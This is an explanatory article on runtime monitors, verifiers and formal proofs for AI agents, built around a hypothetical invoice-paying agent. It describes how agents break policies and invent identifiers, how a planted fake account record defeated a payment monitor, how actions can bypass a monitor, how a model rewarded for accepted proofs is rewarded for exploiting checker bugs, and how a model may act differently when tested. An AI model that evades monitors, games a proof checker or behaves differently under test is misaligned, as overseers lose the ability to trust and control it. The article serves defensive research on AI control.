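- **Test cases.** A manager marks short example runs as allowed or forbidden, and software tries the rule on each. If the manager marks the run with Dana's discount as forbidden, Rule A fails the test. This works only if somebody thinks of the right example.
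- **Generated counterexamples.** Software can also find the example itself. A model translates the instruction in several ways, and a solver looks for the shortest run that one version allows and another forbids. For Rules A and B, it would find a run in which a manager approves one message and the agent sends another. The manager decides whether that should be allowed, and the software discards the versions that disagree. If every version contains the same mistake, the solver has nothing to find.

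Preparing the rules can be manageable for a short policy. *Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents, required a few hours of work for each of three benchmarks, mostly to read the policy and check what the model had written. Its developers still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited their results.

### Safe success, unsafe success and failure

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, sort an agent's runs into three groups:

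- **Safe success:** the agent completes the task and breaks no rules. The invoice agent gets approval and pays Northgate.
- **Unsafe success:** the agent completes the task but breaks at least one rule. It pays Northgate the right amount without approval.
- **Failure:** the agent doesn't complete the task, whether or not it breaks a rule.

The usual success rate is the sum of the first two:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

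Agents can complete most of their tasks and still break rules often. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of runtime and model on office tasks with built-in risks. The agents completed 93.7% of the tasks, but in 70.7% of the completed runs they crossed a safety boundary that the researchers had set in advance. Ordinary tasks contain fewer such risks, so the violation rate in everyday use should be lower.

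Putting the rules in the model's instructions reduces violations but doesn't prevent them all. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to provoke violations. The agent broke the policy in over 98% of them when its instructions didn't include the policy, and in 13 to 15% when they did. Adding a separate model trained to check each action reduced this to about 8%.

### The verifier tax

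Sah and colleagues tested whether blocking forbidden actions leads agents to complete tasks safely. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task three times. GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15 turns per task and GLM-4-9B up to 30.

They compared an ordinary agent with two designs in which the same model also plans and serves as a verifier, checking every proposed action. In one design, the verifier's prompt includes the company's policy. If the verifier rejects an action, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in a row, the runtime carries out the last proposal anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

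On the retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals (the paper's introduction calls this a share of episodes, but the calculation counts proposals). Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task type and design. The table compares the ordinary agent with the one whose verifier had the policy.

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | All successes, with verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, with verifier |
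|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

In this study, safe success was already close to zero without the verifier and was never lower with it. The results therefore don't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, though Dantas and colleagues cite the study for it. The overall success rate also barely changed. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

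A verifier can catch 94% of forbidden proposals and still leave almost no safe successes, because a single violation makes a whole run unsafe. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop gave it access to an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. A language model may not detect an invented name, but ordinary code could check whether each identifier had appeared in an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose such a check.

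They also report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. But these models failed most tasks even when nothing blocked them. Among runs without tool errors, those with a rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those without one. More turns wouldn't have helped much, since raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit on retail tasks from 30 to 80 brought no improvement.

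Nobody has replicated the study, and both models are much weaker than the ones companies now use for agents. The study is good evidence that a verifier can't make an incapable agent useful, but it doesn't show how enforcement affects a capable one.

### When blocking an action helps

Enforcement can even raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added short Python checks that compare each tool call with the contents of the database. Task success rose along with safety, because some of the blocked actions would have left the database in a state where the agent couldn't complete the task.

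Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce rules about sequences of actions. It has the model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tasks came from retail and airline settings, as in the verifier-tax study, but GPT-5 is far stronger than the model used there. Stricter checks can still block a lot of legitimate work, as CaMeL's did in the banking tests.

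Many enforcement studies measure only how much harm the rules prevent. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write rules with three parts: a trigger, such as a payment; a condition, such as an amount above a threshold; and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. The paper reports that these rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action by agents that control a body in a simulated environment. Each rule took milliseconds to check. These figures don't measure how many tasks the agents then completed safely.

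*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to intervene before a violation is imminent. It groups the situations in past runs into a limited number of states and estimates how often agents move from one state to another. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the current run will reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability is too high. In tests with household agents, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37% and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The method therefore reduces unsafe behaviour but does not guarantee safety. It also needs records of earlier runs of the same kind, and its estimates may be wrong after a change of model.

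### Rules that need missing information

A correct rule can still produce false alarms if the monitor lacks information the rule depends on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five general rules on recorded runs from two benchmarks of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and STAC. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information outside the company. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs overall and 79.2% of its harmless banking runs, where legitimate tasks often involve financial actions.

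The false alarms are mainly due to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so every payment breaks the rule. None of the recordings has timestamps either, so a rule that requires an approval from the past 24 hours can't be tested on them. By contrast, τ-bench simulates a conversation, and in 52.5% of its recorded runs the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

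The researchers changed the payment rule to flag a payment only if the payee hadn't appeared in earlier account data. The false alarm rate in banking fell from 44% to 24%, and detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs, but a larger comparison across many models confirmed that the change reduced false alarms.

An attacker can exploit the new rule by planting a line that looks like an account record. One such line made 94% of the flagged banking runs pass. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from the reply to a lookup the agent had made. This defeated the planted lines in every test and caused no extra false alarms, though it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the account system. The two versions gave identical results on recordings without planted lines, so ordinary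 testing would not have revealed the weakness.

Because the study used recordings, it can't show how many tasks the agents would have completed. If a false alarm blocks the payment, the task may fail. If it only sends the manager a question, the delay is short, but a manager who gets such questions about most payments may start approving payments without reading the questions.

### How strong is the evidence?

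Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from the 38 studies they reviewed using GRADE, a system from medical research. In their version, each claim starts at "High" and drops a level for each of four problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, a narrow setting, or too little data. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", the lowest grade, meaning the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the 24.8% to 34.2% translation rate, the verifier tax, the 100% compliance of Agent-C and AgentSpec, and ProbGuard's early warnings. The other two claims, graded "Moderate", are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

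The low grade for the translation rate has proved justified, since the 2026 models scored 93 to 100% on problems from the same benchmark. The other figures could also rise or fall with stronger models.

One person selected the studies for the review. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026 to check that selection, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the first search had missed. Dantas and colleagues also couldn't find a study that reported consistently, for the same tasks, how much of a policy the rules could express, how many tasks the agents completed safely and how much delay the checks added, so a company choosing between these systems would have little to compare.

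## Where do the guarantees stop once an agent is deployed?

Suppose the company requires a separate matching approval for each payment its invoice agent makes, and an engineer has proved that the monitor enforces this rule on every run. Even if the rule is what the company meant, things can still go wrong once the agent is in use.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
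| An action bypasses the monitor | The company gives the agent a browser to download invoices, and the agent uses it to pay on the bank's website |
| A tool's description is wrong | A tool called "check supplier" starts paying overdue balances after an update, but the monitor still treats it as harmless |
| The trusted base has a fault | The code between the monitor and the bank turns one approved request into two payments |
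| The configuration changes | During an outage, an engineer switches to a backup server where the monitor is off |
| A person approves the wrong thing | A forged email gives a new account number for Northgate, and the manager approves "$500 to Northgate" without checking it |
| Permitted actions add up to harm | The agent pays 40 approved invoices early on Thursday, and the company can't pay wages on Friday |

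The theorem remains true in all six cases. A bypass, a wrong description, a fault or a configuration change makes one of its assumptions false. With the forged account number and the missing wages, every assumption holds, but the rule doesn't forbid what happened.

### Bugs in verified software

Formally verified systems can still have bugs in the parts that their proofs assume are correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

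In a system called Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the text of a request. Unverified code packaged the request without separating the two commands, so the server ran both and then gave wrong answers to later requests. An invoice agent would have the same weakness if its payment tool could read part of a payment's reference line as another payment.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

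IronFleet, the third system, had a fault in the tool that ran its verifier. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false.

IronFleet also ignored repeated requests, as a payment system should, but its specification didn't require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that did this, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the omission from the specification a bug, because they understood its consistency property differently. A company that relied on the proof to prevent double payments would probably consider it one.

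The proofs did prevent many bugs. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The unverified systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But verified code can still be expected to have fewer bugs, because a mistake in it can survive only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

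In most cases the boundary code was only a few hundred lines long, so it is practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on this code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its checks gives the verifier something it should reject. A company could test its live monitor the same way, by regularly sending it a forbidden payment of one cent to an account the company owns.

Recent cases follow a similar pattern. kirancodes had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its theorems is

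decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for all data *x* smaller than 1 GB

Claude received the code without the proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't assume there was nothing to find. In over 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean at the time. It also found that a malformed archive could crash the program that reads ZIP files, about which nobody had proved anything.

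*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries known for their formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in software for the messaging service Signal. In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a libcrux developer describes a bug in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction. The developer's test machines had that instruction, so the fallback never ran on them. At the time of writing, Cryspen knew of no bugs in the verified code.

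Kobeissi complains that users can't easily tell where the verified part ends. Some projects now state where it ends. For example, in its announcement about proofs for SP1, a system for checking that programs ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers have to trust, including the translation of the code into Lean, any later compilation, the wording of the theorems and the axioms.

### When the proof checker is wrong

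Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. According to Lean's own account, Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the proof also exploited a different bug in Nanoda. A corrected test version of Lean was available four days after Kumar published the proof. Earlier that month, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, 2026).

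Neither bug is likely to affect an honest proof, because exploiting them takes deliberately malicious code. But a proof checker is supposed to work no matter who wrote the proof, and that matters more now that AI systems write so many. A model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for exploiting bugs in the checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at exploiting these bugs. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel.

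Independent checkers still reduce the risk, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. They matter most for proofs that nobody can read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

### Proofs about the model itself

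Most of these faults would matter less if engineers could prove that the model was honest and had good judgement, but they would first have to specify those properties formally, which is hard. Suppose the agent tells the manager, "The account number matches our records." Ordinary code can check whether it does. But if the agent changed the records an hour ago to match a forged invoice, the statement is true and yet dishonest. A definition of honesty that covers this case has to refer to what the model knows and what the manager will conclude, and researchers haven't agreed on a formal account of either. Good judgement is even harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) acknowledges that even harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

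Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks. A common one is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a distance ε, it requires

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within ε of *x*

This makes sense for images, where a slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. It suits instructions less well, because adding one word can turn "pay" into "don't pay". Such proofs also work only for fairly small networks. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview and so only a rough guide, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases. Testing every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts.

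A more promising method is to search for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. It may be too hard to prove directly that the grid stays stable. But suppose a second network learns a function *V* that measures how far the grid is from its normal state. If a checker can confirm that *V* falls at every step until the grid is back to normal, the grid will settle. The method works here because stability has an exact definition.

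### What testing can guarantee

Without a proof about the model, a company can test the agent and estimate how often it fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent would fail about 300 times in 100,000 runs. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

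The trials also have to be independent. If the company tests 100 invoices ten times each, and the agent always handles a given invoice the same way, the company has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

The bound also stops applying when the inputs change. Suppose the company begins to buy from abroad, so that 5% of its invoices are in foreign currencies, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong. In 100,000 runs, it will make 1,000 mistakes on these invoices alone, even though the original tests were sound. The agent's own presence can cause such a change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which could invalidate a safety record built up over a million miles.

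Test results are less reliable against an adversary, who chooses the agent's inputs. Suppose a particular sentence makes the agent pay whoever sent the invoice, and one ordinary invoice in a million contains it. A test of 1,000 ordinary invoices has a 99.9% chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the sentence can put it in every invoice and get paid each time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also warn that a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

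A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two checks each miss 1% of bad payments independently, one bad payment in 10,000 will get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same payments, the second adds nothing.

### Calculating the risk of a whole run

Probabilistic model checking calculates a failure rate from a description of how a system moves between states. Suppose that at each step the invoice agent continues working with probability 0.9, finishes safely with probability 0.099 and makes an unapproved payment with probability 0.001. If *x* is the probability that a run ever includes an unapproved payment, then

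*x* = 0.9*x* + 0.001, so *x* = 0.01

A risk of one in 1,000 per step becomes one in 100 per run. Real systems have many more states, each with its own equation, and software solves these equations together.

The calculation is exact for the description it is given, but it relies on probabilities that it doesn't produce itself. The risk per run is 3% only if the risk per step is really 0.003. The calculation also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, whereas an agent's next decision can depend on anything in its context. ProbGuard makes the same assumption, and it relies on probabilities estimated from earlier runs.

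Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the problem into parts. Each part of the system guarantees something if its own assumption holds, and that guarantee becomes the next part's assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, illustrate this with a robot that visits residents in a care home:

1. Before the robot sets out, the user layer checks that its plan follows the instructions and the home's rules, such as no visits during rest periods.
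2. The operational layer checks the current conditions. If Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, it blocks that visit.
3. The functional layer keeps the robot's movements within safe limits while it drives.

If *U*, *O* and *F* stand for each layer doing its job, the probability that all three do is

P(*U*, *O*, *F*) = P(*U*) · P(*O* | *U*) · P(*F* | *U*, *O*)

If each factor is 0.99, the result is about 0.97. If engineers know only how often each layer works on its own, they can still conclude that the probability is at least the sum of the three rates minus 2. This lower bound is also 0.97 when each rate is 0.99, but it is −0.2 when each rate is 0.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

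Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can ensure safety, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Their argument about timing is convincing, but it doesn't require three separate programs, since they regard one program that makes the three checks in turn as having the same structure. They leave open two problems that also limit ordinary testing: how to estimate the probabilities when an agent's steps aren't independent, and how to keep the guarantees valid as conditions change.

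### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as about the software around it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that such guarantees are the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more capable than people. They reason that no system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is, so people don't need to understand the system as long as they require a proof of safety for each action it recommends.

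Dalrymple and colleagues turn this into a general design with three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This could prevent harm that the approval rule misses. For the invoice agent, the world model would describe the company's income and bills, and the specification might require at least a 99.9% chance that the company can pay wages on Friday. The verifier would then reject the 40 early payments, although a manager had approved each one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure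 rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Andrew Dickson, in an essay on the limits of formal verification, argues that a formal proof applies only to a model of the world. Verification can't establish whether a large customer will pay its bill on Wednesday. Precise predictions also need detailed data about the current state of the world, which is often unavailable. Dickson notes that the software verification for the Perseverance Mars lander covered bugs in its code, but not the landing or a faulty transistor. He expects at best approximate guarantees over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raises a similar objection about biology. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require knowledge far beyond current science, since scientists can't yet explain about 40% of human RNA.

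*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen, a property called sound overapproximation. The company's model doesn't need the date of a customer's payment if it can safely assume that the money will arrive within 60 days. The paper also argues that certainty and a mere estimate aren't the only options, since a proof can establish that the risk is at most 1%.

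It is hard to make a model broad enough to be correct but narrow enough to be useful. A model in which any customer might never pay is safe, but the verifier would block nearly every payment. It isn't clear that a model of people's behaviour can be both correct and useful. One commenter on the reply asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, and another called the idea of useful overapproximations "risible".

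The defenders would also have a runtime monitor compare the world with the model and switch to a simpler, trusted controller if the two diverge. These guarantees depend on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when one fails. The commenter who dismissed overapproximations therefore went too far in saying that monitoring, though a good idea, is pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. In a related design, the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still recover from the AI's next few actions. This suits a power grid better than a bank transfer, because the backup controller can't reverse a transfer.

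Progress since 2023 has been very uneven. AI is quickly making proofs routine, as Tegmark expected. Metz reports that Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, now helps lead a company that aims to verify software in hours or days instead of years. World models have further to go. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error engineers can measure and analyse formally, and cites early results on parts of the problem. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a learned model safe to act on.

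The largest test of these ideas has changed direction. Dalrymple designed a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled funding for specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's 2026 plan moves the £18 million to verification tools, starts with cybersecurity, and describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely.

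This brings the programme closer to what its critics already accept. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety. There is also good evidence that verified software resists attack. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

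Even there, Ammann notes, whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system. The company with the invoice agent would need evidence that the monitor on its server is the version the proof covers, with the same settings and tool connections, and would need new evidence after every update.
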